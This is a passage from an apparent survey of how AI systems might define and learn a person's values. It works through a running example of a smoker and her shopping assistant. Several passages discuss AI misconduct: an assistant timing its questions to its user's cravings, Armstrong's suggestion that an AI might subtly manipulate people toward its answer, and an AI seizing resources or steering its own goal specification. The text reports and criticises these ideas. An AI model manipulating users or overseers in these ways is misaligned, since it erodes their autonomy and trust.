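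The rule isn't circular if the assistant already knows Mara's values, including her views about how they should change, because it uses her current values to judge a future change. But the 6 and the −4 apply only if her opinion of the treatments stays the same all day, and in the evening she might be glad to be rid of her wish to stop. The assistant would first have to decide whether to judge the treatment by her evening or her morning values. That is the conflict the rule was meant to resolve, so the circularity objection is right in this case. Sotala's rule works better where Mara has a settled view, such as opposing any secret attempt to change her mind.

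Another difficulty is that small approved changes can add up. Suppose Mara's wish to stop has strength 10, and she would refuse any nudge that weakened it by more than 1. She might still accept a nudge of 1 each week to make that week easier. After ten weeks the wish would be gone, although she would have refused that result at the start. The assistant could require the whole sequence to be acceptable under her original values, but this would bring back the risk of lock-in, because those values would also govern changes she later came to want for good reasons, including changes she reached through her own reflection.

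Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such views only indirectly. Its reward functions score actions and states of the world. They suggest letting these functions also score changes from one reward function to another. Mara could then object to the assistant removing her wish to stop, even if she didn't object to losing it some other way. A record of her objections would still need a rule for when they conflict.

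### Preferences formed in the interaction

The envelope and Sotala's rule both assume that Mara has values the assistant hasn't yet affected. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including the interactions researchers use to measure them. They cite experiments in which people judged the same medical treatment differently depending on whether they were given its survival rate or its death rate. If Mara has never thought about nicotine patches, asking her about them may help create the preference the assistant records, because even a short hypothetical question has to describe the options in some way.

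Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern an AI's influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their model tracks a person's preferences and beliefs separately. It also separates what the AI does from how it presents information and choices, so a designer can consider the effect of a menu as well as the effect of an order. They propose five limits on the AI's policy, which they call meta-preferences, although designers would set them:

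- Inner coherence: conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values should stay below a set level.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should not strongly regret the course of events when looking back on it.
- Bounded influence: the AI may shift preferences only so far and so fast, compared with what would have happened under a chosen baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape the person's preferences should not be expected to grow.
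- Empowerment: the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Their version of reflective endorsement uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, as final reward does. Removing Mara's wish to stop could easily pass this test, since she would look back on the year with approval. It might also pass the coherence test, because it ends her conflict. The bound on influence could forbid removing her wish to stop, but it would then also forbid removing her craving if that changed her preferences just as much.

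Kanwal and Tran accept that a life without intervention is an unsuitable baseline for addiction, where intervention may be needed to preserve a person's agency. They criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, but their own framework avoids this only if designers choose suitable baselines and limits. They leave those choices open and call the proposal a starting point. Its main contribution is to require designers to state how much influence is acceptable and which baseline they are measuring it against.

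### Experiments on shifting preferences

Recent experiments give some evidence that ordinary conversations with AI systems can change what people say they value. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 adults in the United States to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to help participants think without recommending a decision, and named no values in the instructions. A control group read fixed AI-written considerations instead.

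Immediately afterwards, participants who had chatted with a model gave more weight than the control group to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. By the next task, which nobody did with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Participants' opinions of the models didn't predict whose values had shifted, so an assistant couldn't detect such a shift by asking Mara whether she had found the assistant helpful.

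A shift that fades quickly can still matter if the learner records it. If the assistant talks to Mara about her smoking and asks straight afterwards what she wants, it may store an answer she would not have given an hour later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) criticises the common practice of collecting feedback immediately after an interaction, and proposes asking people again once they have seen the consequences. Its two-week trial had only eight participants, so it tests whether the method is practical more than how much people's evaluations change.

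The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. People may also come to prefer the AI. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made participants more likely to choose an AI over a human for sharing emotions in future. They chose immediately afterwards, so these experiments can't show whether the preference lasted.

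Over longer periods, some preferences look stable. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. The share using AI daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, yet 92 per cent agreed that their old statements still reflected their preferences. This is evidence against the idea that heavy use quickly changes everything people want. But agreeing with one's own earlier statement is easier than writing it again, and the question concerned AI behaviour, not how people wanted to live. Evidence on assistants that adapt to one person over months, as Mara's would, is even more limited. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research on the effects of different kinds of personalisation as scarce, and notes that some earlier studies covered only short periods.

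## Definitions based on what goes on in a person's mind

Several accounts of what Mara wants fit everything she does but differ on what happens in her mind when she lights a cigarette. Some researchers therefore define values as something in the mind, such as a feeling, a comparison or a procedure for making decisions. Behaviour is then evidence about mental states, as are interviews, psychological experiments and perhaps brain scans. Two people who would act alike in every situation could still have different values under such a definition.

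### Feelings as estimates of reward

Sotala built his definition from reinforcement learning, in four steps:

1. Reward: evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, but an animal can't observe how each action affects that number. Evolution has instead made some events rewarding, such as eating, and others aversive, such as injury.
2. Value: the brain learns to estimate how much reward it can expect from each situation. Researchers call this estimate a value function. A situation with no reward in it can have a high value if it reliably leads to one that has.
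3. Concepts: the brain forms concepts that group together situations with similar prospects of reward.
4. Feeling: each concept acquires affect, a positive or negative feeling that at least partly encodes the estimate.

A person's values can be defined as the concepts that cover situations in which the person was rewarded and that the person has come to value for their own sake. Suppose a cigarette gives Mara a reward of 5, she always smokes it on the balcony after clearing the table, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent. Stepping onto the balcony then has a value of 4.5 and clearing the table 4.05, so both may come to feel pleasant. If she quits smoking and still loves the balcony, it has become an intrinsic value, but if its appeal fades, it was only instrumental.

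Sotala supports the link between value and concepts by citing a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, it represented game states of similar value in similar ways, even when they looked quite different on screen. But DeepMind had trained the program to estimate value, so this shows that such an organisation is possible but doesn't show that brains have it.

The evidence about feelings comes from studies of people. In one study, high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In a survey of American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it independently of their general worldview. Both findings are correlations, and people may also come to feel good about things they already do. For moral values, Sotala relies on Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements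 usually begin with a quick feeling. In one of Haidt's stories, a brother and sister sleep together using two kinds of contraception. Most people who read it immediately say that what the siblings did was wrong, and many then give reasons that the story rules out, such as birth defects.

### Wanting and liking

The most useful distinction in Sotala's paper for Mara's case is between wanting and liking, which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge traced to separate processes in the brain. Wanting is close to appetite or craving, and liking is close to finding something pleasant. Some interventions suppress one and leave the other intact. Sotala focused on liking because things that people want without liking seem closer to compulsions than to values.

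After years of smoking, Mara may crave cigarettes that she no longer enjoys. By this definition, smoking is one of her values if she still enjoys it, but not if she only craves it, however often she smokes. Her evenings could look the same in both cases, so the assistant would have to find out whether she enjoys smoking, which it couldn't learn by counting cigarettes.

Defining values in terms of liking is a normative assumption, though, and Sotala calls it a preliminary conjecture. A novelist who feels driven to finish a book that gives her little pleasure might well say that finishing it is among the things she values most. Sotala presumed that the children in the "Less Is More" task weren't happy to receive fewer treats, but the researchers hadn't reported how the children reacted, which is what matters under his definition.

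An experiment on rats is harder to fit into Sotala's theory than he suggests. Rats normally dislike and avoid very salty tastes, but when their bodies lack salt, they start to want it before they have tasted it in that condition. Sotala takes this as a sign that feelings adjust to the body's needs, as a value function should. But his definition refers to past rewards, and if the taste had always been unpleasant, the new wanting can't be a record of them. He acknowledges that the brain may have several reinforcement-learning systems and that it isn't clear which his theory describes.

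### Sotala's procedure for a value learner

A learner that adopted this definition would go through four stages:

1. Find the person's sources of reward. Sotala's examples include food, the pleasantness of emotions, moral intuitions, and perhaps needs for competence, autonomy and relationships. He expects that an AI could find the rest if it had a suitable definition of a source.
2. Map the person's concepts and the feeling attached to each.
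3. Use the map to rank outcomes, by a process similar to the brain's own.
4. When an outcome is unfamiliar, simulate the person living in it, estimate the rewards they would receive, and infer how they would come to feel about it.

The simulation in the last stage can wrongly favour a future in which Mara has lost her wish to stop smoking, because the simulated Mara smokes happily and her rewards count towards it. The "final reward" objective has a similar flaw, since an assistant following it would remove her wish against her present will. The only safeguard is Sotala's rule that her existing values must approve of the change.

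Sotala acknowledged that his theory isn't specific enough to make new predictions. For example, it wouldn't have predicted that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas, as a rival theory did. He also acknowledged that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires (desires about what to desire). He thought a full explanation would require combining the theory with models in which some parts of the mind pursue short-term rewards and others long-term ones.

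The theory can represent a higher-order desire only as a feeling about a concept. An addict's wish to quit, for example, becomes a bad feeling about being a drug user or a good feeling about quitting. This leaves out part of the wish. If Mara's wish were only a bad feeling about "being a smoker", the assistant could satisfy it by persuading her that people who smoke only in the evening aren't really smokers.

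### Comparisons inside a mental model

Armstrong took a different approach in a 2019 research agenda. Its basic unit is the partial preference, in which a person uses their own mental model to compare situations that differ in one respect. One of his examples is "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Each partial preference has a weight, which is its strength relative to the person's other preferences.

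*One-step hypothetical preferences* gives a formal definition of this kind. Mara's mental model contains variables, such as whether she smokes tonight and whether she coughs tomorrow. A judgement J(S, S′) compares two sets of values for these variables. Its sign shows which set she prefers, and its size is the weight of that preference. The learner must also supply a separate function that connects each set with the possible worlds it describes.

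Very few of a person's preferences are active at any moment. Mara isn't thinking about nicotine patches, politics and her taste in music all at once, though she could answer a question about any of them. Armstrong therefore includes the judgements she would make, aloud or silently, in response to a "one-step hypothetical", a short question or event that brings a mental model to mind without putting her in an unusual state. Each hypothetical must be the first she has faced in some period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones haven't changed her.

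This rules out asking Mara everything. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, allowed an agent one question, or perhaps two, before the person's attitude changed and the later answers became tainted. A reader replied that the original answers might be the tainted ones. Either way, the learner has to predict nearly all the answers, because the definition refers to millions of comparisons that Mara would make if prompted, and she will never make most of them.

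Armstrong claims that this definition avoids the planner-reward theorem, because the theorem concerns what can be inferred from behaviour, and mental models are part of the process that produces behaviour. He still makes a normative assumption, that these comparisons are preferences, and he says explicitly that the universe doesn't force anyone to adopt it. The advantage is that facts about Mara's mind can now count against an account of her preferences. If her morning remark is a routine with no comparison behind it, it expresses no preference, even if it sounds like one.

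The definition also gives some guidance on false beliefs. In Armstrong's example, someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected. If they are wrong, the learner should steer them away from the relationship while keeping their preferences for happiness and respect. Similarly, if Mara smokes only because she thinks it helps her sleep, and it doesn't, the assistant should help her sleep.

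### Combining Mara's preferences

To turn partial preferences into one utility function, Armstrong groups similar ones and generalises each group into a single criterion for ranking all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to weigh them, then raise or lower the weights of these preferences. The learner then puts the rankings on a common scale and adds them up. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, since preferences are rarely complete opposites.

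Suppose Mara's answers reveal two groups of preferences, one for enjoying her evening cigarette, with a weight of 6, and one for staying healthy, with a weight of 5. The learner scores each order from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

| | Usual cigarettes | Half order | Patches only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyment (weight 6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Health (weight 5) | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 6 | 6.8 | 5 |
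| Sum if the health scale also covers serious illness | 10 | 9.2 | 5 |
| Sum if a wish not to want to smoke takes 3 off the weight of enjoyment | 3 | 4.4 | 5 |

The half order scores highest in the first sum, which is the kind of compromise Armstrong expects. But his rankings are supposed to cover all possible worlds, including worlds in which Mara is seriously ill. If such a world gets the 0 on the health scale, the three orders might score 0.8, 0.88 and 1. They now differ much less in health, so the usual cigarettes score highest with the same weights, even though only the designer's choice of worst case has changed.

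Armstrong suggests setting the scale by some general principle or by the trade-offs that people make in their mental models. General principles can have surprising effects. For example, *Toy model piece #2* accepts a method under which a preference that rules out one bad world can affect the result more than a preference that picks out one best world. Asking Mara how much health she would give up for a cigarette is more promising because it uses her own exchange rate, but she would probably give different rates in the evening and in the morning.

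The last row shows the effect of her wish not to want to smoke. It uses a subtraction rule from *Full toy model for preference learning*, in which a robot sorts objects into bins. One of the robot's meta-preferences, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about the bins should matter. Its two preferences about a conveyor belt have weights of 2 and 1, so the subtraction removes both. Mara's wish has a weight of 3, so subtracting it leaves 3 for enjoyment, and the patches score highest. If she gave the wish a weight of 1 in the evening, the totals would be 5, 6 and 5, and the half order would score highest again. Her two moods would then differ in the weight she gives a meta-preference instead of in her preference about the cigarettes, and the assistant would still have to decide which mood to ask her in.

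*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* distinguishes between wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat and not wanting to care about one's weight. The last can cancel a desire to be thin but can't create a desire to be fat. Likewise, Mara's wish can reduce the weight of enjoyment to 0, but however strong it is, it can't make smoking count as bad. Her preference for health has to do that. If someone wished to be free of the craving but had no other reason to stop, the method would leave the assistant indifferent to whether they smoked.

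Armstrong doesn't let meta-preferences automatically override other preferences. A vague desire to live by some formal standard needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, he also prefers to keep a preference in a very weak form rather than delete it, because a weak preference rarely affects a decision, while most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple. The subtraction rule in his toy model is inconsistent with this approach.

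### Replacing the sum

Armstrong later found that simply adding up preferences can contradict the comparisons being added. His example in *Toy model piece #5* has five preferences of equal weight: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D and B over E. If each preference adds half a point to the preferred option and subtracts half a point from the other, A and B both end up with 1, even though the person prefers A to B. B scores as high as A only because the person also prefers it to D and E, which were never compared with A.

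He replaced the sum with a least-squares method. A preference of weight w tries to put its winner w points above its loser, and the learner chooses the utilities that make this total as small as possible:

Σ w × (w − (U(winner) − U(loser)))²

In the example, A now scores 2/3 more than B, and B scores 2/3 more than C.

The new method can rank outcomes differently depending on how the learner groups preferences. Suppose Mara prefers an evening with a cigarette to one without, with a weight of 6, and also has the opposite preference, with a weight of 5. The evening with a cigarette then comes out ahead by 1. If the learner splits the opposite preference into "I don't want to wake up coughing" and "I don't want to smell of smoke", each with a weight of 5, the evening without a cigarette comes out ahead by about 0.9. There may be good reasons to count these as one preference or as two, but Armstrong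 leaves the grouping to machine learning.

Some comparisons have no connection with each other. Suppose Mara prefers smoking her usual brand to smoking a cheap one, with a weight of 4, and, if she had quit, would prefer spending her evenings walking to knitting, with a weight of 2. Since no comparison links the two pairs, Armstrong's convention gives them the same average utility, so the usual brand scores 2, the cheap one −2, walking 1 and knitting −1. Smoking her usual brand therefore ranks above having quit and going for walks, although she has never compared them.

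A reader had raised this problem in the discussion of an earlier version, *Toy model piece #1*. A person might have preferences about how to live once everyone's basic needs are met, and separate preferences about where to live in extreme poverty. The convention makes the good worlds and the bad ones equally good on average. A question comparing the two groups would fix this, and in Mara's case it would be the one she answers differently in the evening and in the morning.

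### What the learner could check its answer against

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the agenda, argued that once designers have chosen a procedure and a model of human beings, there are no further "actual preferences" against which the AI can check its result. In his view, a person is a collection of atoms and has preferences only under some simplified description, which belongs to the AI's model. He thinks designers should aim to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong largely accepts the point. He says his utility function is constructed, not discovered, and that it would be dangerous to assume otherwise while nobody has a method for discovering the right one.

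The assistant could still test parts of its work. If it predicts that Mara would prefer gum to patches, it can ask her. But her answers wouldn't show whether the designer should have included serious illness in the health scale. Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much, because any reasonable version should avoid disasters. The table is consistent with this, since the three versions choose different orders but none would be a disaster for her.

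He also accepts that following the procedure perfectly could still produce a terrible utility function, because some of people's concerns don't fit the format of partial preferences. He would let designers check the result against a few broader standards before an AI acts on it. But if designers can use those standards to overrule the utility function, the standards are part of the definition too, and the procedure doesn't produce them.

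People may also reject the result, because many dislike being told what they really want and would say no to any answer a machine gave them. Armstrong suggests involving them in constructing it. He even raises the possibility of an AI subtly manipulating people towards its answer, if the designers were confident that the answer was safe. A reader objected that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less. Such manipulation would also undermine the purpose of the one-step questions, which is to record what people prefer before the AI has influenced them.

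### Finding preferences in a brain

Nobody can yet look into Mara's brain and see how she compares two evenings. Armstrong imagines that much better brain scanning will exist in the future. Until then, he would rely on psychology and on statements people make when they have no reason to lie. He would work out what a mental symbol means by testing which things in the world it helps to predict. If a pattern of brain activity reliably correlates with cigarettes, it probably represents them. He warns that a learner could overfit by choosing a very complicated pattern that happens to match.

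Steiner thinks most of the difficulty is hidden in this step. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he argues that human values appear only at a particular level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Training an AI to predict people as accurately as possible pushes it towards lower levels, where it may have no concept that matches a human value. At present, an AI might act the same way whether its goal was to keep Mara healthy or to preserve her organs as they are. With better technology, Mara might happily accept artificial lungs to be healthy, while an AI that had learned to preserve her organs would refuse to provide them.

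Another participant in the discussion replied that people's brains also encode things differently, yet travellers learn what foreigners value. An AI could find the cases where its rival interpretations disagree and ask about those. Steiner answered that people who agree about every ordinary case can still reach very different conclusions about new ones, and that their answers about distant possibilities are often contradictory. He also distrusts what people say about how to weigh their own preferences. If Mara says, after a bad week, that she wishes she didn't want anything so badly, an assistant that took this literally would give less weight to her friendships as well as her cigarettes.

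Distant situations are a problem even if the learner can read every symbol. *Models of preferences in distant situations* distinguishes what people now think they would prefer if they were poor from what they would actually prefer. Their actual preferences would depend on how they became poor, since medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment could each affect a person's preferences differently. Mara's view of life as a non-smoker might likewise depend on whether she stopped after a treatment or after a heart attack.

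A comment on *One-step hypothetical preferences* raises the case of someone who prefers an apple today and an orange tomorrow, which seems to break the rule that J can't point both ways. The commenter suspects that nothing in the mind is a preference, and that the word only describes a pattern in what people do. Armstrong answers that the preference is conditional, for instance on what the person ate yesterday. This resolves the fruit example, and it would also let Mara have one preference for evenings and another for mornings without contradiction. But the assistant places only one order a week, so it would still have to choose between them.

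### Doubts about the utility function

Armstrong wants a utility function because it is stable and easy to move from one agent or situation to another. A commenter on the agenda was willing to accept a formal way of combining preferences but doubted that its output should be a utility function. For example, designers might want an AI that lets people correct it, which is a property of how the AI makes decisions. They would have to translate that property into a score for states of the world, and the AI would then have to work back from the score to a way of making decisions, with a chance of error in each translation.

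A reader in the discussion of *A theory of human values* was uneasy about deriving a utility function from someone's basic preferences if that person has no meta-preference for doing so. Mara, for example, might be content to have two views of smoking. Armstrong's method lets people's preferences about the method influence the result, but it always starts from a default that the designers chose, and someone who would rather keep a contradiction still gets a single ranking.

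### Deriving the utility function from a formal model of the agent

Two other proposals aim for a definition precise enough to write as mathematics or code. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including people's brains. Ku looks for the decision algorithm that best describes a person's brain. The algorithm's steps must correspond to causal processes in the brain, it must summarise the person's behaviour compactly, and it should make the person seem as reasonable as possible. Ku then looks within the algorithm for the standards by which the person decides what to value, and works out what those standards imply.

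For Mara, this would mean finding out how she judges her own desires, instead of subtracting one weight from another. The requirement to interpret her as reasonable is a normative assumption, and it strongly affects the result. An interpreter who thinks reasonable people look after their health will describe her differently from one who thinks they enjoy the moment.

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI first looks for agents that could have prevented it from running, then works out which of them are its users, and then helps those users achieve their goals. It gives a candidate goal more weight if the goal is simple and if few randomly chosen policies would achieve it as well as the user does. Suppose a goal takes 50 bits to write down, and only one random policy in 2⁸⁰ would achieve it as well as the user does. Its weight is 2⁻⁵⁰ ×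 2⁸⁰ = 2³⁰. A 10-bit goal that half of all random policies would achieve as well as the user does gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ × 2 = 2⁻⁹.

This rules out the idea that Mara is pursuing the opposite of her goals, because she would be doing it very badly. It assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is reasonable for most of her life, such as finding her way to work. But she keeps failing to quit, so the same assumption counts against quitting being one of her goals.

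### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, published in 2022, is an account of how values form. When an action leads to reward, the brain strengthens the computations that produced it, making them more likely to run in similar circumstances. A "shard" is a group of such computations with a shared history of reward. Shards influence decisions when something in the situation activates them. The balcony and the end of dinner might activate Mara's smoking shard, and her morning cough might activate another shard that grew out of years of running or of praise from her family.

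Sotala's theory treats values as estimates of future reward, but shard theory doesn't. Reward strengthens a shard, but the shard may then favour cigarettes or friends without representing reward at all. This helps to explain why people avoid heroin even if they believe it would be intensely rewarding. They have never taken it, so they have no shard that favours it, and the shards that favour their health and their families oppose it.

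The theory rests on broad claims about how the brain learns and was supported mainly by argument. It fits Mara's inconsistency better than a single utility function does, because her wish to smoke and her wish to stop can both be real and active at different times. But it gives the assistant no rule for weighing one shard against another. If the assistant asks her what to order, her answer depends on which shards are active at that moment, and the assistant could activate the smoking shard by waiting until she had finished dinner.

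## Definitions based on what a person would want after reflection

What a person says she wants may come from a craving after dinner or from guilt the next morning. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore define a person's values as what she would want if she had learned more, thought longer or tried the alternatives. Defining these idealised preferences requires choosing a starting person, a procedure that changes her, and a way to read her preferences from the result.

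A simple version might define what Mara wants now as what Mara, as she is today, would ask for if she read the research on nicotine, lived for a year as a smoker and a year as a non-smoker, and then spent a month comparing the two. If she would ask for patches, then by this definition she wants patches now. She doesn't have to actually do any of this, so she can want to stop smoking even if she never reads a leaflet about quitting.

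### Advice from a better-informed self

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising or scolding them. If a smoker did this with the medical facts about smoking and their desire for cigarettes faded, Brandt would call that desire irrational.

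The outcome of Brandt's test depends on how desires happen to respond to vivid facts. A strong addiction might survive all of them and so pass the test. Allan Gibbard pointed out the opposite problem in 1990. Someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside other people's bodies while they eat might lose the wish to dine in company, but that wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the wish.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and homesick and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and clear fluids would do him more good. Railton imagines a Lonnie who knows everything relevant about his own body and circumstances, and asks what this improved Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want. This is a different question from what the improved Lonnie would want for himself, since he may not be thirsty.

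The same distinction could change what an assistant buys for Mara. An improved Mara with perfect self-control might like to keep a pack of cigarettes in a drawer and smoke one at each wedding. She would also know that the actual Mara would finish the pack by the weekend, so she would want the actual Mara to have none in the house. An assistant that considered only what the improved Mara wanted for herself would order the pack.

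David Lewis's account in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) requires less knowledge but adds a higher-order desire. Valuing something means desiring to desire it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. On this account, Mara's craving isn't enough to make smoking one of her values. She would also have to want the craving, even while vividly imagining life with and without it.

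### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a version of the idea as the goal of a superintelligent AI. The proposal covers humankind as a whole, but much of it applies to one person. Its main character, Fred, wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To find it, the AI would start from detailed knowledge of Fred's brain and apply a procedure that Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. The essay doesn't specify the dynamic, but it describes what the dynamic should take into account:

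- What Fred would want if he knew more, such as which box holds the diamond.
- What he would want if he thought faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week of thought.
- What he would want if he were more the person he wished he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His brain shows that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
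- Which of his desires he would want the dynamic to count, a question about his meta-preferences that the AI has to settle before it works out what he wants.

A further clause, "had grown up farther together", adds the influence of other people, because nobody's values develop in isolation.

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, and it is high if an extrapolated Mara is about equally likely to smoke or to quit. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Mara would resent being given the patches but would also regret being given the cigarettes. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. It is short if she smokes to sleep better and learns that nicotine keeps her awake, because she will readily accept the correction. When the distance is long, her present self would find the result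 incomprehensible.

If spread and muddle are too high, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky also wants distance to weaken reasons to act more than it weakens warnings. Suppose our very distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand. That would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not a reason to encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake.

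The essay recommends a stricter limit for human helpers. They shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too inclined to interfere for someone's own good. Mara's assistant has records of her cigarettes and remarks but no model of her brain, so the same limit seems right for it. It could tell her that nicotine may be disturbing her sleep, but it couldn't overrule her because of what she might think in twenty years.

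### Utility as the result of a long deliberation

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* uses that term for any attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value in idealised conditions. Yudkowsky's essay leaves the dynamic to later work. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to give a precise definition. With Mara as the person, the construction runs roughly as follows:

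1. Record in detail what Mara perceives and how she responds.
2. Define a mathematical model of her as the simplest program that fits the record.
3. Define an imaginary environment in which the model can spend centuries reflecting on what is good, with a powerful computer to help.
4. Let U be the utility function that the model produces at the end.
5. Give the AI the goal of maximising U.

A commentary, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, compares U with the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰), which is easy to define but which nobody could find by counting. The hope is that an AI could at least approximate U without running the whole deliberation.

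The approximation is possible for primes because a theorem implies that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime. No such theorem exists for Mara's deliberation, so the learner would have to estimate the result from what it knows about her. It would have to predict how the program in step 2 behaves in conditions quite unlike those in the record and what centuries of deliberation would produce, then work out how the resulting U scores the outcomes of each action.

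Suppose the assistant simplifies all this to two possible results, Smoke and Stop, and thinks Stop has a 70 per cent chance. With the scores it used at the start, the usual cigarettes average 3, the half order 6.3 and patches 7.6, so it buys patches. The calculation is Dewey's, but the probabilities now have a definite meaning, as the chances that Mara's long deliberation would end in each result. Her morning remark is evidence for Stop to the extent that someone like her is more likely to make it if her deliberation would end in Stop than if it would end in Smoke.

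In principle, that supplies the link between evidence and values that Dewey left to the designers. But nobody has watched a person think for centuries, so the assistant has no records that pair morning remarks with final conclusions. The designer who trusts behaviour and the one who trusts considered statements could both adopt Christiano's definition and still disagree about where Mara's reflection would lead.

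Early readers of the proposal also objected that a foolish person might deliberate for centuries and produce a foolish U, and nobody knew how wise the starting person had to be. An AI might seize enormous resources to compute the answer more accurately, or run simulations detailed enough to suffer. If the imagined deliberator responded to the AI's plans, the AI might be able to get a goal that was easy to satisfy, so one reader suggested that the deliberation should take no input. Christiano presented the construction as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

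The deliberator could judge either worlds or actions. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano compares an AI that maximises the expected score of the resulting world with one that maximises the expected score of its own action, where each score is the one he would give after idealised reflection. If actions are scored, the reflective person, rather than the AI, works out how to choose under uncertainty. A reflective Mara could approve of a world in which she no longer smokes and still object to an assistant that secretly cancels her order. Christiano left open whether scoring actions is a satisfactory replacement, because maximising expected utility over worlds may be a useful principle for organising an AI system.

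### Whether one person could be fully informed

The simple version requires Mara to compare smoking with quitting, so she has to know what both lives are like. Reading about them may not be enough. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that some experiences have to be lived to be understood, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another properly. Someone who grew up in a big city, for example, can't find out what it is like to know only life in an Amish community. Sobel considered a version in which the person forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, but he doubted that anyone would then judge reliably.

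Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A person would need different abilities, and perhaps a different character, to absorb so much information. Suppose Mara experienced a thousand lives and came to regard all bodily pleasures as trivial. She might advise today's Mara to give up cigarettes, coffee and dancing. Today's Mara could reasonably ask why the tastes of someone so different from her should determine what is good for her.

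A modest procedure avoids most of this. Mara could read for an hour and spend a month without cigarettes, and she would still be recognisably Mara. But a month may be too short for the craving to pass, and she would learn little about life as a non-smoker at sixty. Christiano's construction doesn't require the deliberator to live every possible life, but centuries in an imaginary room would presumably change her a great deal. Procedures that could correct more can also do more to change the person whose values they were supposed to reveal.

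### When the order of the questions decides the answer

Sotala's suggestion that a learner predict how a person would settle a conflict requires a much less drastic change. It relies on Haidt's account of what people do when their intuitions clash. In Haidt's example, abortion may feel wrong to people when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. If neither feeling is clearly stronger, they may go back and forth, building a case for each side, until one side feels right. A learner with a good model of Mara's intuitions could simulate this process and predict which side she would choose.

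A prediction of what a person would want after reflection describes how she would actually reach a conclusion, and she may stop reflecting for poor reasons, such as being tired or having found a persuasive phrase. Yudkowsky would correct for some of this by imagining that she thought faster and knew more. Sotala suggests that the learner could consider far more of her intuitions at once than she can, and point out scenarios she would have missed. This might improve her reasoning, but it also gives the learner influence over the result.

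Sotala adds that an intuition on the losing side of a dilemma may become weaker. If it also matters to another dilemma, the order in which the person considers them can affect their conclusions. Suppose Mara has three intuitions, with strengths of 8 for seeing her friends, 7 for protecting her health and 6 for enjoying cigarettes. She must decide whether to keep smoking, which sets enjoyment against health, and whether to keep meeting her friends in a smoky bar, which sets seeing them against health. Each time, the stronger intuition wins and the other drops to half its strength.

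| Order | Answer to the first question | Answer to the second question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking, then the bar | Health (7) beats enjoyment (6) | Company (8) beats health (7) | She quits and keeps going to the bar |
| The bar, then smoking | Company (8) beats health (7), which falls to 3.5 | Enjoyment (6) beats health (3.5) | She smokes and keeps going to the bar |

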